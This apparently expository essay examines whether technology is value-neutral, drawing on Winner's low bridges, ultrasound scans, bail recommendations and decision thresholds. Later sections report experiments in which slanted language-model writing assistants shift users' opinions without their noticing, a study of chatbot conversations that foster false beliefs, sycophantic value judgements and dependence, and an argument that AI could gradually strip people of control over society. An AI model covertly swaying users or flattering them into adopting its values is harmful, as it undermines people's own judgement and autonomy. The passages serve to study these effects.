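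Researchers often discover functions. Biologists found out what the heart does, historians use archives to work out why a city built a road, and sociologists have argued that totem poles strengthen a group's identity even if nobody in the group intends it. Heyndels argues that if a historian can establish that the Dutch built sea dikes to protect people from floods, the historian has found a moral value in the dikes by ordinary empirical research.

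Pitt could accept most of this and answer that the Dutch were the ones who wanted to protect people. Heyndels nearly agrees, tracing the values in objects to what people intended or carelessly overlooked. Heyndels also allows an object's value to change if most people start using it for something better or worse than its makers intended. On this view, value depends partly on use, as defenders of neutrality have always said.

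Miller's better reply to Pitt is that objects outlast the decisions behind them. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to wheelchair users, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water pipes and power lines. Even if everyone who runs the subway today wants it to be accessible, it still shuts out the same passengers. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. The people who wrote such old programs have usually left, and their successors may not know why a particular line is there. Unlike an ordinary decision, one built into a subway or a program keeps having effects after everyone has changed their mind. This is true whether or not anyone calls the result a "value".

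### Ends that change with the means

The other half of the thesis, that users bring their aims with them, conflicts with the American philosopher John Dewey's account of how people form aims. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners find that they like the taste of the roasted meat. From then on, whenever people want pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and set it on fire.

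Dewey's first premise is that people judge whether an end is worth having partly by what they must give up for it and what else it leads to. This is why burning down a house to roast a pig is absurd. It would not be absurd if people fixed their ends first and then looked for any means that worked. His second premise is that a new tool changes what people must give up and what else follows, so it can give them good reason to revise their ends. Once there are ovens, for example, a family can sensibly want roast pork every Sunday.

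A defender of neutrality can answer that the family always wanted to eat well, so the oven changed only a minor aim that served a deeper one. That answer works for pork, but to defend neutrality in every case, they have to find a deeper aim that never changes, and the only candidates may be as vague as "living well". Almost anything a person does with a tool could count as serving an aim like that, so we would learn little from the claim that tools only serve their users' ends.

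The German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued more broadly in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) that technology influences which ends people consider at all, and that nobody chose this influence as a means to anything. Northern Public Radio's *Technology of the gun* (2022) notes that he doesn't dispute that tools are instruments. He argues that people choose their ends among things they already understand in some way. To a farmer, a field may be an inheritance to look after or a quantity of wheat. He adds that modern technology brings with it one particular understanding, in which everything appears as a stock of resources to be extracted, stored and used. The usual English term for such a stock is "standing-reserve" (Swer, *Determining technology*, 2014). Heidegger's example is the Rhine, which a power station turns into a supplier of water pressure.

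The second premise is the weak one. People treated forests as timber long before there were power stations, and an engineer who calculates a river's output can still go swimming in it. The argument is also about a whole civilisation's outlook, so we can't use it to predict how any single tool will affect its users. Swer observes that the two sides often reach different conclusions because people who call technology neutral tend to examine single objects, while their opponents tend to examine large systems.

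### The dispute over the low bridges

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that some objects are political in themselves, apart from how anyone uses them. He reasoned that a design can make something easy for one group and hard for another, and that deciding who can do what is a political matter. The finished object goes on having that effect whatever its later users intend.

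Winner's most famous example was about 200 bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. He wrote that Robert Moses, who ran the region's public works for decades, had them built too low for buses so that poor and Black people who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputes almost every part of this story. It came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied on two interviews decades later, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a regional planner. Parkways throughout the United States already barred buses and lorries, with one known exception, so raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and let no buses through. There were also other ways to reach the beaches, including ordinary roads and a railway. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained that an 80-cent fare was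 sending low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead.

Later measurements gave Caro's story some support. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Campanella (2017) examined the Southern State Parkway, where Shapiro said Moses had ordered low bridges. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Campanella compared 20 of the parkway's original bridges with 20 on other parkways of the time and found Moses's substantially lower. The eastbound clearances averaged 107.6 inches, or just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. The difference makes it harder to believe Moses was simply following normal practice, but it can't establish his motive.

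Since the rules already kept buses out, the low bridges would have made little difference until someone wanted to lift the ban. They would matter then because raising 200 bridges would cost far more than voting to change a rule. If Moses did intend the bridges to exclude people, they would probably have done it this way. Miller describes this kind of lasting effect.

Heyndels points out that the philosophical argument doesn't depend on the history. Pitt claims that objects *cannot* contain values, so a hypothetical bridge built low to keep poor people off the beach is enough of a counterexample. But the history matters to anyone who wants to know how often design actually controls people. In this case, the parkway rules and the train fare probably did more to keep poor people away than the low bridges did.

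Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of society and that nuclear power, for example, fits badly with democracy. *The Question of the Neutrality of Technology* (1996), a dissertation, rejects the general version of this claim, citing studies in which workplaces with the same equipment had considerable freedom in how they organised themselves.

### What an ultrasound scan does to a decision

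In the examples so far, a design makes an action easier or harder. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, is more interested in how tools affect what people see and which decisions they face. He argues that people make moral decisions based on how a situation appears to them and what choices it seems to offer, and that instruments influence both. Instruments therefore help to form moral decisions, even if nobody designed them to.

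In the Netherlands at the time, pregnant women could have two routine ultrasound scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the chance of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. The second, at 20 weeks, checked for physical defects. Abortion was legal under certain conditions until week 24.

Verbeek argues that a scan presents the fetus as a person. At 11 weeks the fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn and seems to float in space, separate from its mother. The scan also presents the fetus as a patient, with measurements and risks. The parents then have to make a decision and, in Verbeek's words, "expecting a child" becomes "choosing a child". Even refusing the scan is now a decision they may have to defend to others.

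These effects can favour opposite choices. A lifelike picture may strengthen the parents' attachment and discourage abortion, while the discovery of a defect may encourage it. Verbeek cites a 2006 Dutch newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. This evidence is thin, and the scan may have either changed what parents wanted or given them information that let them act on a wish they already had.

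Verbeek studies technology by describing how people experience it, and Miller notes that experiences differ. Verbeek has written that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. But Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, recalled feeling like a superhero and knowing that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. The effect seems to depend on the person and the setting as well as the gun.

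A tool's effect also depends on the people who operate it. Rentmeester and Hogan, in *Phenomenology, Pregnancy, and the Ultrasound*, argue that scans need not alienate a mother from her pregnancy if the sonographer explains what is happening and tries to understand her situation. *The technological mediation of morality*, a 2021 essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, draws a similar lesson from Verbeek's work, that technology is never quite neutral but its designers and users all have some influence over what it comes to mean.

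### Four claims that the debate runs together

People who say that technology isn't neutral may mean that tools change what is cheap to do, what users notice and believe, what users want, or which users prosper in competition. These are separate claims, and a defender of neutrality can accept most of them:

| What the tool changes | Example | Can tools still carry no values? | Can they still only serve users' ends? |
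|---|---|---|---|
| What is cheap to do | A fast train makes a trip to the theatre worthwhile | Yes | Yes |
| What users notice and believe | A scan reveals a defect | Yes | Yes, unless the new belief changes their aims |
| What users want | A bookseller comes to care about sales per shelf | Yes | No |
| Which users prosper | A harvester suits large farms | Yes | Yes for each user, but the mix of aims in the group changes |

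An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies presents the philosopher David Morrow's example of a new train. A woman who loves musicals lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes her nine hours, so she usually goes to a local theatre. When a new train cuts the outing to five hours, she starts going to Broadway, though her tastes haven't changed.

Morrow thinks lower costs are enough to refute neutrality, because they can lead to bad results even when users are neither bad nor ignorant. Suppose ten people fish in the same lake. An extra load of fish sells for £50 and does £100 of damage to future catches, which costs each of the ten £10. With rods, an extra load takes £60 worth of effort, so nobody catches one, because they would lose £20. With nets, it takes only £20 worth of effort, so the person who catches it gains £20. If all ten catch one,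 each ends up £70 worse off.

The IEET essay objects that people who know they are emptying the lake deserve some of the blame. That is fair, but it doesn't help the ten fishers much, since any one who stopped would lose another £20. The example shows that harm from a tool doesn't always come from its users' bad motives or ignorance, but it doesn't refute the idea that values belong to people, since the fishers' aims never changed. The essay also points out that lower costs can do good. If cheap sensors let the village monitor everyone's catch, it could enforce a limit.

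Changes in what users notice are also compatible with Pitt's position. A telescope adds to an astronomer's beliefs, and a faulty one adds false beliefs, but neither has to change what the astronomer is trying to find out. Similarly, the software that named birds and highlighted part of the photo influenced its users' answers, but they still wanted to name the bird correctly.

A tool that changes what its users want does more than serve the aims they started with. Pitt could still say that the new wants belong to the users, and so maintain that tools carry no values. But people usually rely on that claim for reassurance that they remain in charge of their own aims, and Pitt's argument about where values are located doesn't provide that reassurance. Whether decision tools change people's aims is a question for experiments and field studies.

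Competition can change a group's aims even if no individual's aims change. Winner studied a tomato-harvesting machine that only large farms could afford. It increased the supply and lowered the price, so small farms earned less from the same crop. Suppose half of a region's tomatoes come from growers who want the biggest possible harvest and half from growers who want to keep a small family farm going. If the first group's output grows by 10% a year and the second group's shrinks by 5%, the first group will grow 81% of the tomatoes after ten years. The machine has served the people who bought it, and every grower still has the same aim, but the aim of maximizing the harvest now guides most of the region's production instead of half. A defender of neutrality can accept this too, but it gives the small farmers no reason to regard the machine as neutral.

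### Who decides what the machine predicts

Before a machine can help make a decision, someone must choose which outcome it will predict, how much each kind of mistake matters, and the probability at which to act. Records of past cases can't supply these choices, which are decisions about purposes even when they appear in a program as numbers.

Pitt once asked Winner's supporters to look at the plans for a bridge and point to the value. A program makes that easier. By the rule for when to jump back from a possible snake, a program that acts above a probability of t is treating a miss as

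(1 − t) / t

times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 5% for recommending a biopsy makes a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A threshold of 50%, which many programs use unless someone changes it, makes the two equally bad. By Miller's definition this ratio is a value, since it ranks one outcome above another. By Pitt's, it only records someone's decision, or the fact that nobody made one.

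The inference isn't always safe. A clinic that can do only 40 biopsies a week may set the threshold at whatever level selects 40 patients, so the threshold mostly reflects its budget. Like the bars on the bench, the threshold might have another reasonable justification, and an outsider would have to ask the clinic why it chose that level.

Pregnancy screening shows how a threshold can replace a user's purposes. A scan gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. To be certain, a woman at the time needed an amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which by Verbeek's figure caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. A clinic therefore has to decide how high the probability must be before it recommends the test. If the test finds every case, the choice looks like this:

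| Probability of Down's syndrome at the threshold | Tests needed to find one case | Miscarriages caused per case found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

Data can't show which row is right. One couple might end an affected pregnancy and want the test at 1 in 1,000. Another might continue the pregnancy whatever the result, and refuse the test even at 1 in 50. If the clinic tells both couples only that they are "high risk" and should have the test, it substitutes its own view of the two harms for theirs. If it tells them the probability that the pregnancy is affected and the risk of miscarriage, they can apply their own view. The tool then serves their purposes much better, though, as Verbeek would point out, it has still given them a decision they may not have wanted.

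The choice of outcome is easier to overlook because it comes first. Suppose a college can train a formula to predict either first-year marks or whether students finish their degrees. One applicant has a predicted mark of 68 and a 75% chance of finishing, and another has a predicted mark of 62 and a 90% chance. The two formulas rank them in opposite orders, and both may be accurate. Colleges have a practical reason to prefer marks, which are available within a year. Dawes settled for the faculty's ratings of Oregon's psychology students for the same reason.

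It isn't always wrong to replace a user's purpose with someone else's. New York law required the bail judges in Kleinberg's study to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so a score that predicts this risk replaces any other aims a judge may have with the lawmakers' aims. Many people would want that from a court. A patient making decisions about their own body has a much stronger claim than a judge to have their own aims count.

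Pitt worries that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine for their own choices. Miller replies that people also use neutrality as an excuse, as when arms dealers say that they only supply tools. Both excuses are available in a decision loop, where the company can say that the clinic chose to use its software, and the clinic can say that it followed the software's advice. Recording who set the threshold, and why, would make both excuses harder to use, and would not require agreement on whether a threshold is a value.

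A record would also help people remember old decisions. A threshold is easy to change, but only if someone still knows that it exists and that it reflects a judgement about harm. If better treatment has made a missed case less serious, an unreviewed program will keep using the old ratio.

Even a target that users chose can gradually replace the aim behind it. Dewey held that people revise their ends sensibly when they can see what pursuing them leads to, but a decision loop adjusts only to the outcomes it records. If the college selects students by predicted marks and then checks only their marks, it will see the marks improve and conclude that the formula works. Fewer students may be finishing their degrees, but the college won't learn this from the loop unless it also records who finishes.

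## What evidence is there that decision tools change what people aim at?

People who decide differently after getting a new tool may still have the same aims. A judge who starts releasing more defendants may now believe they are less dangerous, which is a change in beliefs, or may expect less blame when a release goes wrong, which is a change in incentives. The judge's aims have changed only if the judge now cares more about keeping people out of jail or less about preventing crime.

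The decisions can look identical in all three cases, but the cases should differ in what the judge does later. A judge who was acting on a false belief should return to the old decisions after learning the facts, and one who was responding to an incentive should return to them when the incentive ends. A judge who has acquired a new desire should keep making the new decisions after either event.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

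After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. From March 2011, the officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist that included past convictions and missed court dates. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score itself. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a short reason, such as "flight risk".

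Albright studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail, meaning release without posting money, rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

The closest comparison is between defendants with 13 points, for whom the law recommended leniency, and those with 14, for whom it recommended nothing. After the law, judges granted lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often to defendants with 13 points than to those with 14. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because defendants with 14 points also had a worse risk label and more past felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among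 defendants with 14 points.

The law also required judges to be told the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already used in about 80% of cases. If the labels caused all of the earlier 6.5-point gap, using them every time would have widened it to 8.1 points. In that extreme case, the labels would account for 1.6 of the 6.2 points and the recommendation for 4.6. After allowing for this, Albright puts the recommendation's effect at 30% to 40%.

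If the recommendation had only informed judges about risk, it should have made little difference, because they usually knew the risk level already. Albright thinks it changed their incentives. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistake is visible only if the judge was lenient. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for misconduct > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

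Suppose that money bail leads to jail half the time, and that a judge rates jailing someone as 2 units bad and being blamed for a defendant's misconduct as 10 units bad. The judge will require money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the judge can pass half of the blame to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance now goes free, even though the judge's estimate of the risk and dislike of crime haven't changed.

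The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, or because it persuaded them that they had been too harsh, which would be a change in desires. Withdrawing the recommendation would help distinguish between these explanations. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, which found that releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. This suggests that the recommendations had worked as an incentive, since a new desire should have lasted, but the authorities changed the risk predictions at the same time.

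McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a related effect, in which a mistake costs the decision-maker more if it went against the recommendation. Let c₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, c₂ the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves, and Δ the extra penalty for doing so against advice. By the same rule as for jumping back from a possible snake, a judge who faces only the first two costs has a threshold of c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) for jailing someone. After a recommendation to jail, it falls to

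c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If the losses from the two errors are 1 and 4 and the extra penalty is 5, the threshold for jailing a defendant falls from 20% to 10%. Suppose a judge considers the recommendation, adds some facts the algorithm lacks, and estimates the risk at 15%. The judge will jail the defendant because of the penalty, and the extra facts will have made no difference. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often and make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Making no recommendation withholds some information from the judge, but it removes the penalty for acting on what the judge knows.

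If the penalty for making a mistake after ignoring advice is an audit or bad publicity, the person's incentives have changed. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow that a mistake may simply feel worse to someone who ignored advice, which is closer to a change in desires. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large either penalty is.

### Writing assistants with opinions

A tool can also influence people who have nothing to gain by agreeing with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

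People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in any given sentence. Haste explains part of this, but even people who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's slant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in survey answers were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the suggestions contradicted, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced.

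Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found larger shifts in two later experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. People who just read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing moved less, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

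In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again people moved towards the assistant's view. Neither warning some people about the slant before they wrote nor telling others straight afterwards reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

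Warnings do work in some settings. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Without a warning, the chatbot lowered their agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people had first read that the chatbot was biased against their political party, it lowered their agreement by only 0.86 or 0.93, depending on the strength of the warning. The warning also did some harm, because it protected people's false beliefs. The results may differ because someone in a debate knows that the other side is trying to persuade them, while someone writing an essay is concentrating on the next sentence.

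To study how the suggestions affect writers, Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed 19 people's writing sessions, asked them what they had been thinking, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out their own ideas, so the writers spent their time judging the machine's ideas and then elaborating on them. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt fully in control because they could edit everything.

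These experiments show changes in opinion, but an opinion about a policy depends on both beliefs and desires. Someone may come to support standardised tests because they now believe that the tests predict success at university, or because they have started to care more about treating all applicants alike. A single rating of the policy can't separate the two, but researchers could ask people what they think the tests achieve and, separately, how much they care about each of those effects. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

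### Rankings and value capture

There is better evidence of lasting change in institutions that are judged by a number for years. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools annually, using measures such as their students' entrance-test scores. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, uses interviews with school staff to describe how the schools reorganised themselves around the rankings. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some also placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time.

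That worked because leaving out the lowest scores raises the median. Suppose five students have scores of 152, 156, 160, 164 and 168, so the median is 160. If the school moves the two weakest to evening classes, the median of the other three is 164, and the school looks more selective even though it has the same students.

Much of this was a response to incentives. Many deans thought the rankings were misleading, but applicants, employers and donors used them, and a school that fell in them could lose all three. Espeland and Sauder also describe something closer to a change in desires, in which people came to judge their school and their own work by the school's rank. Interviews are reasonable evidence for this because they record people's reasons as well as their decisions. But people may misremember what they cared about before the rankings existed, and there were no similar unranked schools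 to compare them with.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change "value capture". *Value Capture* (2024) describes people who start with rich and subtle values and then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. They are captured when the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up walking on a sore knee to reach the daily target. The bookseller who came to care mostly about sales per shelf is another example.

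Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that institutions design the numbers so that strangers can compare many cases quickly, which means leaving out whatever is hard to count or matters only in one place. A person who adopts such a number as a goal gets an aim that nobody fitted to their own life, and may stop adjusting it with experience. For example, law school applicants had to ask what they wanted from a school before there was a single ranking, but now they can simply try to get into the highest-ranked school that will take them.

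Nguyen's account distinguishes between two deans who behave in the same way. One pursues a higher rank to keep the school's funding, and would stop if the magazine that publishes the ranking closed. The other thinks being a better school means having a higher rank, and would look for another ranking if that happened. Only the second dean's values have been captured. However, Nguyen argues from examples and doesn't measure how common each kind of dean is.

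### Asking a chatbot what to value

Unlike a step counter, which offers one fixed goal, a chatbot will answer almost any question about what a person ought to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for signs that a conversation might give users false beliefs, lead them to adopt the chatbot's value judgements, or lead them to act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and had a Claude model rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

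In this table, the severe rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column covers conversations with at least moderate potential in which users' words suggested that the harm had happened:

| What the conversation might affect | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
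| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The second row concerns desires. In a severe case, a user might keep asking the chatbot what is right and wrong, and say that they trust only its guidance. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. Disempowerment potential of any kind was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

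Some users' values may have changed even though the study confirmed no cases, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and users might not have noticed or mentioned a change. The study therefore measured opportunities for change much better than change itself. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

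In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings changed. Anthropic says users usually asked for these judgements and rarely objected to them, so it expects that making chatbots less sycophantic would help but not be enough.

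### Losing influence without changing one's mind

People's aims could also come to matter less even if nobody's desires change. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this could happen across a whole society, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments, markets and cultures respond to people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. For instance, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI systems did most of the work, that reason would be weaker.

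Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and politics without any AI system seizing power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In their account, firms and governments replace people with machines because the machines are cheaper or better, and each replacement may look sensible. The resulting losses of human influence reinforce one another, because those with economic power influence culture and politics, which in turn influence the economy.

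Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the argument about gradual disempowerment, suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone before machines replace either. If the work of these teams doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, the economy could move away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The tomato harvester similarly changed the aims behind a region's crop, although no individual grower's aims changed.

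*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, objects that handing decisions to machines could be good for people if the machines reliably serve human interests, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. It also asks why people couldn't fix problems as they appear, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

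The disagreement depends largely on whose interests the machines serve. If each person has an AI adviser that acts in their interest, they can ask it where a policy will lead and oppose the policy in time. But companies and governments will run many of the systems, and a machine can do what a company wants while the company drifts away from what its customers and workers want. People may also find it hard to reverse the process once they have lost the economic and political influence needed to do so. Nobody has observed the whole process, and the studies of judges and chatbot users test parts of it at most, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

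### Would people endorse the change?

Tools can also help people find their own aims and keep to them. Someone who wants to save but always spends what is left can arrange for the bank to move £100 to a savings account on payday. A chatbot can ask a user what matters to them and set out several points of view, which Sharma and colleagues rate as carrying no risk of distorting values. Even the Kentucky recommendation may have helped judges in this way. Judges are legally supposed to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. If fear of blame had been making them set it higher, the recommendation freed them to do what the law already required. But the recommendation also reflected the legislature's aims. Albright calculates that the cut-off score would have been 4 instead of 14 if it had matched the judges' earlier leniency.

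People often welcome the new aims they acquire from teachers, friends and books, so a change in desires is not always a loss. A reasonable test is whether they endorse the change once they understand how it came about. Some of Claude's users clearly did not. After sending relatives or former partners messages that the chatbot had drafted, they wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

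Satisfaction alone doesn't show that people endorse how a tool changed them. The users who gave high ratings after adopting false beliefs didn't understand how the conversation had affected them. The people who learned that their writing assistant had been slanted are harder to judge, because they kept their new opinions and may have endorsed them. But most people in those experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, so they may not have accepted that their opinions had changed. The researchers had recorded opinions weeks earlier, so they could have shown each person their old answer beside the new one and asked which they stood by.

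A deeper problem with the test is that people judge the change by the values they have now. A dean who has come to believe that rank is what makes a law school good will approve of the reorganisation in hindsight. The dean's values of ten years ago wouldn't settle the matter either, because people can't always appreciate an aim before they have it. A student who takes up the violin to please a parent may come to love music in a way they couldn't have imagined beforehand.

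Time away from the tool would make the test more informative. If the bookseller stopped looking at the sales report for three months and still cared mostly about sales per shelf, the new aim would at least not depend on a daily reminder. A written record of the original aim would help too. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Similarly, someone asking a chatbot about a family quarrel could first write down that they want to stay close to their sister, then check the chatbot's draft against that before sending it.
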